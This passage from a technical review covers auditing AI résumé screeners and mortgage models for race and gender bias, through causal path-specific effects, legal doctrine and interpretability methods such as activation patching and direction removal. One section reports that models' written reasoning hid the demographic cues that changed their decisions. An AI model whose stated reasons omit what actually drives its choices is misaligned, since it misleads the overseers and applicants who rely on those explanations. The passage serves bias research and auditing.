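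Unlimited queries to the model don't help, because the missing fact is about the applicant. An auditor can easily see how the model scores a résumé with a better degree and the old address, but nobody knows which address each person would have had.

Recent work offers ways around the problem. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists assumptions that make such an effect identifiable. One is that certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds, which no data can confirm. Another approach replaces the witness on one of its routes with a "twin", a random draw from the same distribution. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) examines the resulting effects, which can be estimated but measure something slightly different from the original effect. Nabi and Shpitser argue that when an effect is not identifiable,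 admitting failure is better than applying an improvised correction that may leave the discrimination in place.

### PopResume

Yu and colleagues published the first application of these methods to résumé screening by language models in March 2026. No public collection of résumés records all the variables they needed, and swapping names on existing résumés would not have worked because it breaks the link between the name and the rest of the résumé.

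The researchers built 60,884 résumés for five occupations: nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction laborers. A Census Bureau survey supplied real combinations of gender, race, age, state and education for workers aged 18 to 44. The researchers predicted years of experience using a long-running household survey, and drew first names from Social Security records by gender and age and surnames from census tables by race. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with fictional schools and employers, so that stray differences in wording could not affect the score.

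Four models read the résumés as text, and four read them as images with and without a synthetic photograph. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite read both text and images. Each model scored the applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100. Education and experience were the justified mediators, and name and state were the proxies.

The estimator has to supply averages for combinations that rarely occur, such as women's names with men's qualifications. In outline, it does so in three steps:

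1. Learn from the scored résumés how the average score depends on group, qualifications and proxies.
2. Average those scores over the proxies found in one group and the qualifications found in the other, adjusting for age and for whichever of race and gender is not under study.
3. Correct the result with a second model that predicts group membership from the other variables, and uses the prediction to reweight the résumés.

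Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because errors in one model have little effect on the estimate if the corresponding part of the other is accurate. The researchers always fitted the models on four fifths of the data and applied them to the remaining fifth. They called an effect significant if its 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero.

Five occupations, three formats, two protected attributes and four models per format made 120 cases, in which the researchers picked out five patterns. The patterns can overlap:

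- In 49 of the 80 cases without a photograph, the direct effect was significant even though no résumé stated the applicant's race or gender.
- In 6 of the 120 cases, direct and indirect effects cancelled out and left no significant total.
- In 6, only the route through qualifications mattered.
- In 6, only the route through names and states mattered.
- In 53, both of these routes mattered.

The table gives examples in points on the 100-point scale. A positive number means an advantage for men in the first three rows and for White applicants in the last.

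| Model and occupation | Total | Direct | Qualifications | Name and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | −0.03 | −0.88 | +1.63 | −0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, accountants | +2.34 | +3.37 | +2.02 | −3.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, schoolteachers | +0.98 | +0.09 | +0.83 | +0.05 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, software developers | −0.77 | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.75 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. GPT-4o-mini gave male and female software developers the same average score, so a comparison of outcomes would have shown no sign of discrimination. According to the estimates, however, men gained 1.6 points through qualifications and lost the same amount through the other routes. Most effects in the study were this size or smaller, but adding a photograph could have a much larger effect. InternVL2-8B scored male and female construction laborers almost equally when their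 résumés had no photographs, but scored men 7.2 points higher when they did. Nearly all of that gap was a direct effect. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of the 20 comparisons.

The analysis uses only inputs and outputs, so it works on models whose weights are secret, such as GPT-4o. Path-specific fairness is therefore an alternative to both tracing activations and counting outcomes. Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, also work without using the model's internals. In their method, the user draws a causal graph and the model generates each variable only from the text of its causes. They suggest auditors could use this to test a model for discrimination.

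### How far to trust the estimates

A model that reads only text should show no direct effect if the mediators cover everything on the page. Yu and colleagues take the 49 direct effects as a sign that models infer the attribute from names or education and then use it. But they also sorted the mediators into coarse groups to keep the estimates stable. First names became typically male, typically female or neutral, fifty states became four regions, and seven levels of education became three. The model saw the exact name and degree. If men and women in the middle education group differ in how many hold a bachelor's degree, the estimator will count the model's response to that difference as direct discrimination.

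Some of the estimates are also suspicious because the direct and proxy effects nearly cancel. For accountants, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had a direct effect of 5.3 points in favor of men and a proxy effect of 6.2 points in favor of women, with a total effect of only 1.1 points. Llama's estimates for accountants in the table look similar. A first name nearly determines gender, so the data contain few women with typically male names, and the method may be unable to separate the effect of the name from that of gender. An auditor could check by changing only the name on a résumé, which requires no estimation.

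The way the profiles are constructed probably makes names too weak a signal of race. Yu and colleagues assume that first names depend only on gender and age, and surnames only on race. Black and White applicants of the same age and gender therefore get first names from the same list, so the distinctively Black first names that many paired tests rely on are no more common among Black profiles than among White ones. Yu and colleagues also compare White applicants with everyone else, so opposite effects for Black and Asian applicants could cancel out.

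The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows a model's true degree of bias, so they could not check their estimates against it. They propose training models with a known bias along one route and testing whether the method recovers it. Until someone runs that test, the five patterns are better evidence that opposing effects can offset each other in a total than that any particular model discriminates by a particular route.

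### Who decides which mediators are permissible

Critics object that education reflects discrimination too. If segregated schools left Black applicants with fewer degrees, an auditor who classifies education as a "business necessity" excuses an effect of that segregation. *Griggs* concerned an education requirement, and labeling education as justified in advance assumes what the employer would have to prove.

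Defenders reply that the method takes the labels as inputs. Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of disallowed routes "domain specific" and give the example of a fitness test, which may be appropriate for construction workers but not for accountants. *Fair Enough?* (2023) recommends discussing the role of each variable before choosing any measure of fairness. On this view, making the labels explicit is an advantage. In the running example, two people who disagree about whether education is a permissible route can accept the same estimates, but one will call 3 points of the gap unjustified and the other all 9.

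An auditor still has to decide how to treat variables that nobody has labeled. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two defaults, and choosing between them in effect assigns the burden of proof. A skeptic treats every route from the protected attribute as suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it, whereas the "benevolent" view accepts every route unless it passes through a proxy. If no one has classified an applicant's hobbies, a route through them counts against the model on the first view but not on the second.

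Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim have done the most to connect this choice to legal doctrine. Their *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) divides an observed disparity by mechanism, so that an auditor can add up the parts that business necessity does not cover. Their *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) uses the same idea to relate two measures of fairness that usually conflict. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, and predictive parity requires that a given prediction mean the same for every group. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that statistical parity is appropriate if business necessity covers no route, that predictive parity is appropriate if it covers all of them, and that most cases fall in between.

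A permissible route may also carry too much disparity. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes strong business necessity, which permits any disparity along a route, from a weak form, which permits a difference in predicted outcomes but forbids the decision rule from enlarging it. Suppose differences in experience give every applicant in one group a 52 percent chance of doing well in a job and every applicant in another a 48 percent chance. An employer who hires everyone above 50 percent turns a 4-point gap in predicted success into a 100-point gap in hiring rates. The weak form forbids the 96 points added by the hiring rule, even though experience is a legitimate consideration.

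### Measuring proxies

The other label, "proxy", is also less clear than it looks, since almost any feature carries some information about race or sex. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a numerical test. Sharma works for the online lender Upstart but writes in a personal capacity. In lending, Sharma notes, reviewers often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists by a mixture of judgment and correlation. A correlation can miss a feature that reveals little on average but has one value found almost only in a single group. So Sharma looks at the most revealing value, and flags the feature if the group's share among people with that value reaches a threshold:

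T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of applicants, and B is how many times as common the value must be inside the group as outside it. If B is 19, the threshold is 95 percent for a group that makes up half of the applicants and 37 percent for a group that makes up 3 percent. A flat threshold of 95 percent would protect the smaller group much less, because it would flag only values at least 614 times as common inside that group as outside it.

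Sharma lets the lender choose B and suggests calibrating it against features that reviewers already accept. Credit scores, for example, differ clearly between demographic groups, but lenders do not treat them as proxies. The test measures how much a feature reveals about a person's demographic group, but people must still decide how much is acceptable. The test does not measure whether a model uses that information.

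*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) defines a proxy by logic instead of statistics. A feature is a proxy if, in some context, knowing it lets one deduce the protected attribute. In the German credit data the paper uses, no woman is both single and borrowing to buy a car. Suppose one lender approves car loans for single people and another approves them for single men. The two lenders treat everyone in the data identically, but if an auditor changes such a man's gender to female, only the second lender changes its decision. Sonna and Grastien prove that whenever a proxy exists, one can construct a pair like this in which only one process counts as biased. They therefore extend the definition of bias to decisions whose every sufficient explanation either mentions the protected attribute or applies only to people who share it.

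### Whether race is something one can change

The auditor in that example tested the second lender on a kind of woman who does not appear in the data. The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu raise a deeper problem with such comparisons. Kohler-Hausmann argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019) that race is not a treatment that can be applied to a person while leaving the rest of that person unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann made a similar argument about sex and machine learning in 2020. They would say that social expectations about what women study are part of what it is to be a woman in a given society, not a later effect of it. If so, the arrow from sex to department choice does not represent a cause, and "the same applicant, but of another race" does not describe anyone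 in particular.

Kilbertus and colleagues accept that interventions on race or gender are hard even to conceive, and recommend intervening on proxies instead. An auditor can change the name on a résumé, so the paired test is still possible, but this does not fully answer the objection. To call the result race discrimination, the auditor still has to explain what the name means to people and why treating résumés differently because of it is wrong. Kohler-Hausmann thinks that kind of account should come first.

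A second reply is to make a weaker claim. The estimator in PopResume uses only averages and frequencies found in the data, so a skeptic can read its output as a description of what the gap would be if one group's résumés listed the other group's qualifications. This reading doesn't require anyone's race to change, but under it the output no longer shows that anyone lost points *because of* race, which is the phrase the statute uses.

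### From measuring to correcting

People who hold this view usually want to remove the unfair part as well as measure it, but the methods for removing it have problems. Kilbertus and colleagues analyze a model whose score depends on a proxy and on another feature that the proxy affects. Suppose past employers passed over people with Black-coded names, leaving them with two years less experience on average, and a model awards 1.5 points per year of experience. Even without the name as an input, the model would score them 3 points lower on average. To cancel the name's whole influence, it would need the name as an input and would have to add 3 points for Black-coded names. It would then fail a paired test, which changes the name but holds experience fixed. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust employment test scores on the basis of race, so an American employer that made this correction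 could be liable.

Chiappa and Gillam would instead correct the experience, so that an applicant with six years and a Black-coded name counted as having eight. This correction still treats two people with identical work histories differently. Chiappa and Gillam prefer it to the method of Nabi and Shpitser, which keeps the unfair effect within a narrow range but ignores each applicant's actual experience because it averages over the affected variables.

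Nilforoshan and colleagues question the goal itself. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), they proved that decision rules satisfying the common causal definitions of fairness, including path-specific fairness, are almost always worse by everyone's standards than some available alternative. In their college admissions example, anyone who values both academic preparation and diversity would prefer a different policy. One prominent definition would even force a college to admit every applicant with the same probability. Roughly, it ties each applicant's chances to those of the person they would have been in another group, who may have had different grades. Real applicants with those grades are tied to other counterfactual people, and these links eventually connect everyone.

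The theorem is about rules that a designer imposes on decisions, and an auditor who divides a gap into 6 points and 3 points imposes no such rule. But this reply holds only while the division is used just to diagnose the gap. If a court or regulator treated every nonzero effect through a proxy as unlawful, employers would have to build models that satisfy that rule, and the drawbacks that Nilforoshan and colleagues describe would follow.

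## The case for tracing routes inside the model

Yu and colleagues could only estimate path-specific effects from the models' scores, but a researcher with a model's weights can intervene on the computation itself. Such an intervention can show whether the model used a name and which components carried its influence to the answer, even if the name never appears in the model's written reasoning. It can also suggest a repair. If changing one part of the network removes the name's effect, an auditor can keep that change, rerun the audit, and measure whether the disparity has shrunk and whether the model still works.

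*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) sketches a hypothetical tool that would let a hiring manager check whether a résumé screener relies on names or geographic cues, and remove that reliance. Researchers have tried most of the methods the tool would need, but mainly on small models and on tasks simpler than hiring.

### What written reasoning leaves out

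The easiest way to find out why a model rejected a job applicant is to ask it. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and an employer might offer that text as proof that only qualifications affected the decision. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether the text would reveal discrimination.

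Researchers gave models résumés, including 111 real ones from information technology, with names that signaled race and gender. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. With bare prompts like those in earlier research, the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o then recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White candidates with the same résumés. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Across all the experiments, the gaps reached 12 percentage points and always favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps persisted when the researchers deleted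 every phrase about diversity from Meta's description.

When models that explained their decisions showed a significant gap, the researchers searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o read them, but found no mention of race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in a setting where it favored Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision changed with the demographic signal on 63 résumés, and it did not acknowledge the signal in its reasoning for any of them.

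An explanation that shows no sign of racial bias is therefore poor evidence that a model ignored race. But Karvonen and Marks found the gaps with paired tests, so their result is stronger evidence against relying on written reasons than for looking inside the model.

Some employers have one model summarize each résumé and a person or another model decide from the summary. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines nearly a million such summaries, generated from 1,073 résumés for 232 job titles, with names varied to suggest different races and genders. It separates facts taken from the résumé from evaluative wording. The name mainly affected the evaluative wording, and those differences made later hiring judgments by language models less stable. A summary is a mediator that anyone can read, so an auditor who can obtain the summaries can trace this part of the route without either model's weights.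 Inside a single model, the mediators are lists of numbers, and tracing a route through them takes other methods.

### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. To probe a résumé screener for race, the researcher would run several thousand résumés through it, save the activations at one layer, and train the classifier on most of them, using the race that each name signals as the label. If the classifier correctly labels 95 percent of the remaining résumés, that layer contains information about race.

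Finding information in a model's activations with a probe does not show that the model uses it. A model that may have to begin a letter with "Dear Ms. Washington" needs to keep the name available, whether or not the name affects its decision. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that activations can contain information by coincidence, and that it is hard to separate what the model has learned from what the probe has learned. A probe that finds nothing also proves little, because it may be too simple or attached to the wrong layer. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change an activation and see whether the output changes.

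### Activation patching

Activation patching does this by replacing an activation with its value from another input. Suppose a résumé with a White-coded name gives "yes" a lead of 1.2 logits over "no", and the same résumé with a Black-coded name gives a lead of 0.9. The name swap has lowered the lead by 0.3. To find out how much of that passes through one attention head, a researcher runs the model three times:

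1. Run the résumé with the White-coded name and record the lead, 1.2.
2. Run it with the Black-coded name, record the lead, 0.9, and save the activations.
3. Run the first version again, but replace the head's output with the value saved in step 2. Everything after the head recomputes as usual. The lead is now 1.0.

The patch lowered the lead by 0.2 out of 0.3, so the head can account for two thirds of the effect on this résumé. The model would still answer "yes" in all three runs, but on a weaker résumé with a starting lead of 0.2, the same drop of 0.3 would change the answer to "no".

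The two versions of the prompt must line up token by token, or the researcher will copy an activation into the wrong position. Rarer names often split into more tokens than common ones, so the researcher has to choose names with the same number of tokens or adjust the text around them.

Vig and colleagues introduced this approach to the study of bias in language models. They treated each component as a mediator in Pearl's sense, so that patching it measures its natural indirect effect. They tested GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, on prompts such as "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a 3.1 percent probability of being the next word and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, about 94 times as high.

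One study of attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model could continue with "was caring", which makes "she" the nurse, or "was screaming", which makes "she" the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he" and measured how much of the resulting shift in the model's prediction each head carried. In the small version of GPT-2, which has 144 heads, patching only 10 of them had as much effect as patching all 144. The first six heads the procedure picked were in two neighboring layers in the middle of the network. A copy of the model with random weights showed no such pattern, so training must have produced it.

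These sentences are very different from job applications. The researchers also dropped sentences from the main analysis if the swap had a negative or weak effect on them. This left 87 of 160 sentences for the small model and more than doubled the average effect. A tester who discarded the résumés on which a name made no difference would also find a larger average effect, but it would apply only to the remaining résumés.

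### Path patching

Two thirds of the effect passes through the head in the invented example, but activation patching does not show where it goes next. The head adds its output to the residual stream, from which every later layer can read. Path patching isolates one of these connections. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, describe the method as two more runs after the two original ones. For the connection between the head and an MLP in a later layer, they would go as follows:

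1. Run the résumé with the White-coded name, insert the head's output from the other version, and save what the later MLP computes as a result. Keep the components between the two at their original values.
2. Run the résumé with the White-coded name once more, leave the head alone, and insert only the saved output of the MLP.

If the lead falls to 1.05, this connection carries 0.15 of the total effect of 0.3, which is half of that total and three quarters of the head's own effect. The rest of the head's effect reaches the output in other ways, perhaps directly or through other layers. The researcher can also let the components between the head and the MLP recompute, and the result then includes indirect routes between the two. An expert who reports that a "path" carries half of the effect should say whether that figure includes indirect routes.

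### Why the shares need not add up to one

If one head accounts for two thirds of the effect, the other components' shares may not add up to the remaining third. Patching a second head might also lower the lead from 1.2 to 1.0, while patching both lowers it only to 0.9. Each head would then account for two thirds on its own, and their shares would add up to four thirds. This happens when the heads have overlapping effects. The shares can also add up to less than one if a later layer responds only when two heads change together. A component may even have a negative share. If patching a third head raised the lead to 1.3, that head would be counteracting part of the name's influence.

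When Vig and colleagues patched attention heads in GPT-2 one at a time, the effects added up to within 11.3 percent of the effect of patching all the heads together. In the small GPT-2 model, the effects of individual neurons added up to only 4.0, whereas patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Part of this gap may come from the measure, which compared ratios of probabilities, because ratios multiply. Ten independent changes that each raise a ratio by 60 percent raise it by nearly 11,000 percent together, but the separate increases add up to 600 percent. Differences in logits avoid this problem because they are logarithms of such ratios.

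The head's share also depends on the direction of the patch. The researcher could start from the résumé with the Black-coded name, where the lead is 0.9, and restore the head's original output. If the lead rose only to 1.0, the head's share would be one third instead of two thirds. The same ambiguity allowed an auditor to attribute either 5 or 7 points of a gap to qualifications, depending on the order of the changes. Access to the activations makes both calculations possible but does not determine which gives the head's "true" share.

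### A route through a search engine

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues applied both kinds of patching to five retrieval models, which rank documents by how well they match a search query and can be used in search engines for job listings. They used 118 queries for which gender should make no difference, and documents in male, female and neutral versions. They traced what made the model score one version higher than another.

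The influence began at the gendered words, before the first layer had processed them. In the two versions of the DistilBERT model, it then passed through a few attention heads in the last two layers. The same heads mattered in all three comparisons of documents: male with neutral, female with neutral, and male with female. In MiniLM, a smaller model, the influence spread over more heads.

To confirm that these heads mattered, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average, a technique called mean ablation. The score gaps between versions generally shrank. But in the comparisons with neutral documents, ablation did not help for the pairs with the largest gaps, where the neutral word also appeared in the query. One query was "when is a partner too tall?", so a document containing "partner" matched it better than one containing a gendered word. The heads carried information about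 gender and also about matching words, which a search engine is supposed to use.

Path patching had located the heads correctly but had not shown what they did. An auditor who found the same heads in a résumé screener would have to check whether they also match the applicant's skills with the job description before calling them a route for gender. The researchers also tried steering, which means adding a vector to the activations. Positive steering at the attention heads favored female documents and negative steering favored male ones, as expected. Steering at the input shrank the gap in both directions, and the researchers could not rule out that it had merely added noise.

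### Removing a direction

Patching one component at a time is slow, and many components may carry the same information. Karvonen and Marks instead removed information about race and gender from the whole network. Their method assumes that the model represents each attribute roughly as a direction in the space of activations, so that moving along it makes the activation look more like those for one group and less like those for the other. At each layer, they proceeded in four steps:

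1. Run prompts that signal each group and average the activations for each.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and rescale the result to get a direction, u, of length one.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. Whenever the model processes a résumé, move every activation along u until it lies at b.

For an activation v and a single attribute, the last step is

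new v = v − (v · u − b)u

where v · u measures how far v lies along the direction. Suppose the averages for the two groups are 5 and 3, so that b is 4. An activation at 3.2 moves up to 4 and one at 5.1 moves down to 4, while everything at right angles to u stays the same. Later components that read only this direction can no longer distinguish the applicants. Information about race may survive in other directions, however, so the researchers still had to test whether the decisions changed.

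They could edit only models with public weights, so they used four of these instead of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o. In one of the four, Mistral Small, Meta's company description had raised the racial gap from 2 to 11 points despite the warnings against bias. After the edit, the gaps in all four models were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The directions came from separate short, synthetic prompts on which the models had shown little bias. The edit still worked on real résumés, with different companies, and when the models were told to select only the top 10 percent.

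The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, and 1.1 and 3.7 for two Gemma-3 models. In settings where the models had been unbiased, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 percent. An earlier version of the edit, which moved activations to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

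A plaintiff could offer such an edited model as a less discriminatory alternative. But MMLU does not test résumé screening, so it is a poor guide to whether the edited model would serve the employer as well as the original. The plaintiff's expert would also need to compare how well the two models pick good workers.

The most distinctive evidence for internal methods comes from a test in which Karvonen and Marks signaled race without using names. They added a line to anonymous résumés saying the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. The models favored the applicants from Howard and Morehouse. A paired test can detect this preference but not explain it, because colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus. When the researchers removed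 the race direction they had derived from prompts about other people, most of the gap disappeared.

That result suggests, but does not prove, that the models were inferring race from the college and using it. Names convey education and income as well as race, so a direction derived from them may also capture other differences between colleges. Still, the result is evidence about why a gap exists, which the unedited model's outputs could not have provided. The edit changes every layer and every token at once, so it does not identify a route.

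### Sparse autoencoder features

A direction derived from two groups of names captures only a distinction that the researcher already had in mind. A sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody chose in advance. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary and then to reconstruct the original activation from that sum. Since only a few features are active at a time, many of them respond to something a person can recognize, such as legal language or the name of a city. To test whether a feature matters, a researcher sets it to zero, converts the remaining features back into an activation, and lets the model continue. The feature's effect on an answer is

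log probability of the answer with the feature − log probability with the feature set to zero

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used such features to test whether a model can lose a stereotype without losing the ability to recognize a name. They gave Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, lists of eight words and told it to label each word. It had to assign a race or gender to names and to 41 professions, and a level of education to professions. They measured bias by how far the model's labels for professions departed from an even split between groups or, for education, from U.S. labor statistics.

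The researchers selected features in two ways. Attribution picks the features that most raise the probability of the model's answer. They estimated this effect from gradients instead of removing each feature in turn. Correlation picks the features that tend to be active when a particular group appears. They took the top 100 features per layer by each method and set them to zero. The table gives some of the results.

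| Features removed | Effect on bias | Recognition of names |
|---|---|---|
| Race of names, by attribution | Race bias fell 34.2% | Fell 2.1% |
| Gender of names, by attribution | Gender bias fell 6.1% | Rose 0.8% |
| Race, chosen by both methods | Race bias rose by over 95% in some cases | Unchanged |
| Race of professions, by correlation | Race bias hardly changed | Fell 14.5% |
| Education, by attribution | Education bias rose 75.5% | Not applicable |
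| Education, by correlation | Education bias fell 30.7% | Not applicable |

The top two rows support the case for internal repairs. The model assigned professions more evenly but could still identify which names were typical of which group, so at least part of the stereotype depends on features that are not needed to make that identification. The average improvement did not extend to every job. Removing the race features reduced the bias for engineers and developers but increased it for janitors and carpenters.

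The increases show why a repair needs testing. When the researchers removed the education features that attribution had selected, the model defaulted to the most common answer and gave almost every teacher a bachelor's degree. The features had apparently helped it distinguish between professions, and without them its answers were further from the labor statistics. *Fairness Pruning*, which describes experiments on models of up to 3 billion parameters, identifies another way a repair can go wrong. Its method selected neurons by how differently they responded to demographic groups, whether they pushed the answer toward a stereotype or away from it, so switching them off could increase or reduce bias. Switching off at most 40 neurons in one small model preserved 99.5 percent of its performance on general tests, which shows that an edit can leave a model's general abilities almost intact without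 having the intended effect on bias.

Feature labels can also mislead. The features that Shan and Mueller found most influential responded to formal and technical language, not to words about race or gender. The researchers interpret these features as proxies for stereotypes about competence. But formal and technical language in a résumé might also be a sign of relevant experience, and zeroing these features would not show which interpretation is right.

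### Why some biases are easier to locate than others

If a bias depends on a few components, repairing it is more practical and its route through the model is easier to explain. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) compares two protected attributes in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP had to choose an occupation for the person in each of 25,416 photographs. It labeled 78 percent of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39 percent of the male doctors.

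The researchers looked for attention heads whose output resembled descriptions of gender or age, then applied mean ablation to them. They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the predicted occupation has no connection with the person's group and 1 if the connection is perfect. Averaged over occupations with a significant disparity, the results were:

| | Heads ablated | V before | V after | V after ablating random heads |
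|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4 of 384 | 0.381 | 0.362 | 0.381 |
| Age | 3 of 384 | 0.224 | 0.222 | 0.226 |

The random heads came from the same layers, so the result for gender depends on which four heads are ablated. The model's overall accuracy rose slightly. Among doctors, V fell from 0.399 to 0.212, and ablating just one head in the final layer reduced it by 0.162. The model correctly labeled 13 percent of female doctors before ablation, 26 percent with that head ablated, and 30 percent with all four ablated.

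Yasser and colleagues say that the single head accounts for 87 percent of the reduction for doctors. This does not mean that the other three account for only 13 percent, because the separate effects of the four heads add up to 0.246, well above their joint effect of 0.187. Ablating all four removed about half of the measured bias for doctors but only 5 percent of the bias overall, which qualifies the headline claim that gender bias is concentrated in four heads. Most of the overall bias must lie in components that the method did not select. The ablation also made the model more likely to label nurses as doctors, and its accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points.

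CLIP recognized 89 percent of young guards and 45 percent of older ones, and ablating the three heads picked for age did not improve the figure for older guards. Many components may share the information about age, or the search, which relied on short descriptions such as "elderly", may have picked the wrong heads; the researchers leave both possibilities open. There was also less age bias to find, with significant disparities in 7 occupations compared with 19 for gender, and only 29 of the guards were older. An employer therefore could not cite a failed search for "age heads" as proof that its model does not use age.

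The test for gender had an advantage over the random comparison. The researchers chose its selection thresholds by trying 2,400 combinations on the same photographs they used for the final measurement, and kept the one that most reduced bias without lowering accuracy. For the comparison, they ablated only ten random sets and did not pick the best of them. A test on new photographs would show how much of the reduction in bias came from this search.

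Claims about language models also depend on what counts as "localized". In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) studied the connections between components in two versions of GPT-2 and in Llama-2. They had the models complete sentences such as "Afghan people are so" and compared the activations with those for "Emirati people are so", which names a nationality for which they had observed no bias. To estimate the importance of every connection, they used a fast approximation to path patching that takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the network.

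The researchers conclude that bias is highly localized, because the most important connections were concentrated in certain layers. But reducing their measure of bias by 90 percent took the top 40 percent of connections in the smaller GPT-2 and Llama-2, and the top 60 percent in the larger GPT-2. That is far less concentrated than the 10 heads out of 144 that Vig and colleagues found. The measure was the total probability of positive words, or of male words in the gender tests, among the ten most likely continuations. This total could also fall because the model had stopped working properly.

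When the researchers corrupted fewer connections, from 400 to 3,000 depending on the model, bias fell in 11 of 12 tests but rose by 8.9 percent in the other. Some of these changes made the models worse at other tasks. In the smaller GPT-2, a 36 percent reduction in nationality bias came with a 23 percent drop on a test of grammatical judgment and a 20 percent drop on recognizing names of people and places. In Llama-2, a similar reduction for a slightly different sentence had almost no effect on either test. The important connections for gender and for nationality barely overlapped, so an auditor who found the connections behind one bias could not assume that they also explained the other. The important connections for nationality also changed with the wording of the sentence.

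### From a component to a conclusion

None of these experiments used path patching to trace how a name affects a hiring decision. Karvonen and Marks studied hiring but edited the whole network at once, while the researchers who traced individual components used search queries, photographs or short sentences. The methods would work in the same way on a résumé screener with public weights, but it is an open question whether they would find a compact route there.

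The hiring experiments also show how much an audit's findings depend on the choice of inputs. An auditor who patched one of the four open models using a bare prompt would have found little or no effect, and might have reported that the name had no route to the decision. When a company description was added, the same model produced a gap on the same résumés. Findings may also differ between jobs. A head that carries most of a name's influence on applications for nursing jobs may carry little of it on applications for accounting jobs, and only more tests can show whether it does.

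Even for the inputs tested, a patch creates a state that real résumés may never produce, in which one head responds to a Black-coded name while the rest of the network processes a White-coded one. The patch's effect shows how the head can change the answer under those conditions. In the running example, an expert could say that replacing the head's output with its value under the other name lowered the lead of "yes" by 0.2 logits on this résumé, out of the 0.3 that the name swap caused. This establishes at most that the head carries part of the name's effect on the résumés tested.

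## Whether unused demographic information inside a model counts against it

In most of the experiments so far, researchers started with a gap in a model's outputs and looked for its source. An auditor can also find racial differences inside a model whose decisions show no gap. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, argue that fair outputs alone do not make such a model safe to use. Both work at the Bank of England but do not write on its behalf, and the paper is a preliminary draft.

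### A mortgage model with no gap in approvals

The researchers wrote 1,500 pairs of fictitious mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and US county, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The main model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model with 48 layers. It had to answer "A" to approve an application or "B" to deny it.

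Gemma approved 27.27 percent of the applications with White names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. Its answers differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favoring the White name and 10 the Black name. With so few split pairs, the data rule out a gap of more than about three quarters of a percentage point. The difference between the logits for "A" and "B" showed no racial gap either. Gemma approved more applications as credit scores rose, so it was evidently using the information in the applications.

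Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the residual stream at the last position. At each layer, they subtracted the activation for the White name from that for the Black name in every pair and averaged the differences. The length of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies information about race but learns not to use it, and suppresses it in the last layer as a final safeguard.

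The lengths are weaker evidence for this account than they look. The average difference was about 1 percent of the size of a typical activation at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it grew roughly in proportion to the activations. The final drop may come from the rescaling step before the logits. Erasing the difference should have made the paired activations point in more similar directions, but in the last layer their directions became slightly less similar.

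### Steering the decisions

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers added multiples of it to the stream:

steered activation = original activation ± α × average difference

A plus sign pushes an application toward the Black-name average, and a minus sign pushes it toward the White-name average. When α is 1, the push is about as large as the average effect of changing the name. The tests used α values from 5 to 40 on 100 pairs of applications, in which Gemma had approved 32 applications with White names and 31 with Black names.

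| Applications | Push toward | Reversal tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names, approved | Black average | Denial | Almost all reversed at α = 40 in layers 18 to 24 |
| Black names, approved | White average | Denial | Few reversed |
| White names, denied | Black average | Approval | Few reversed |
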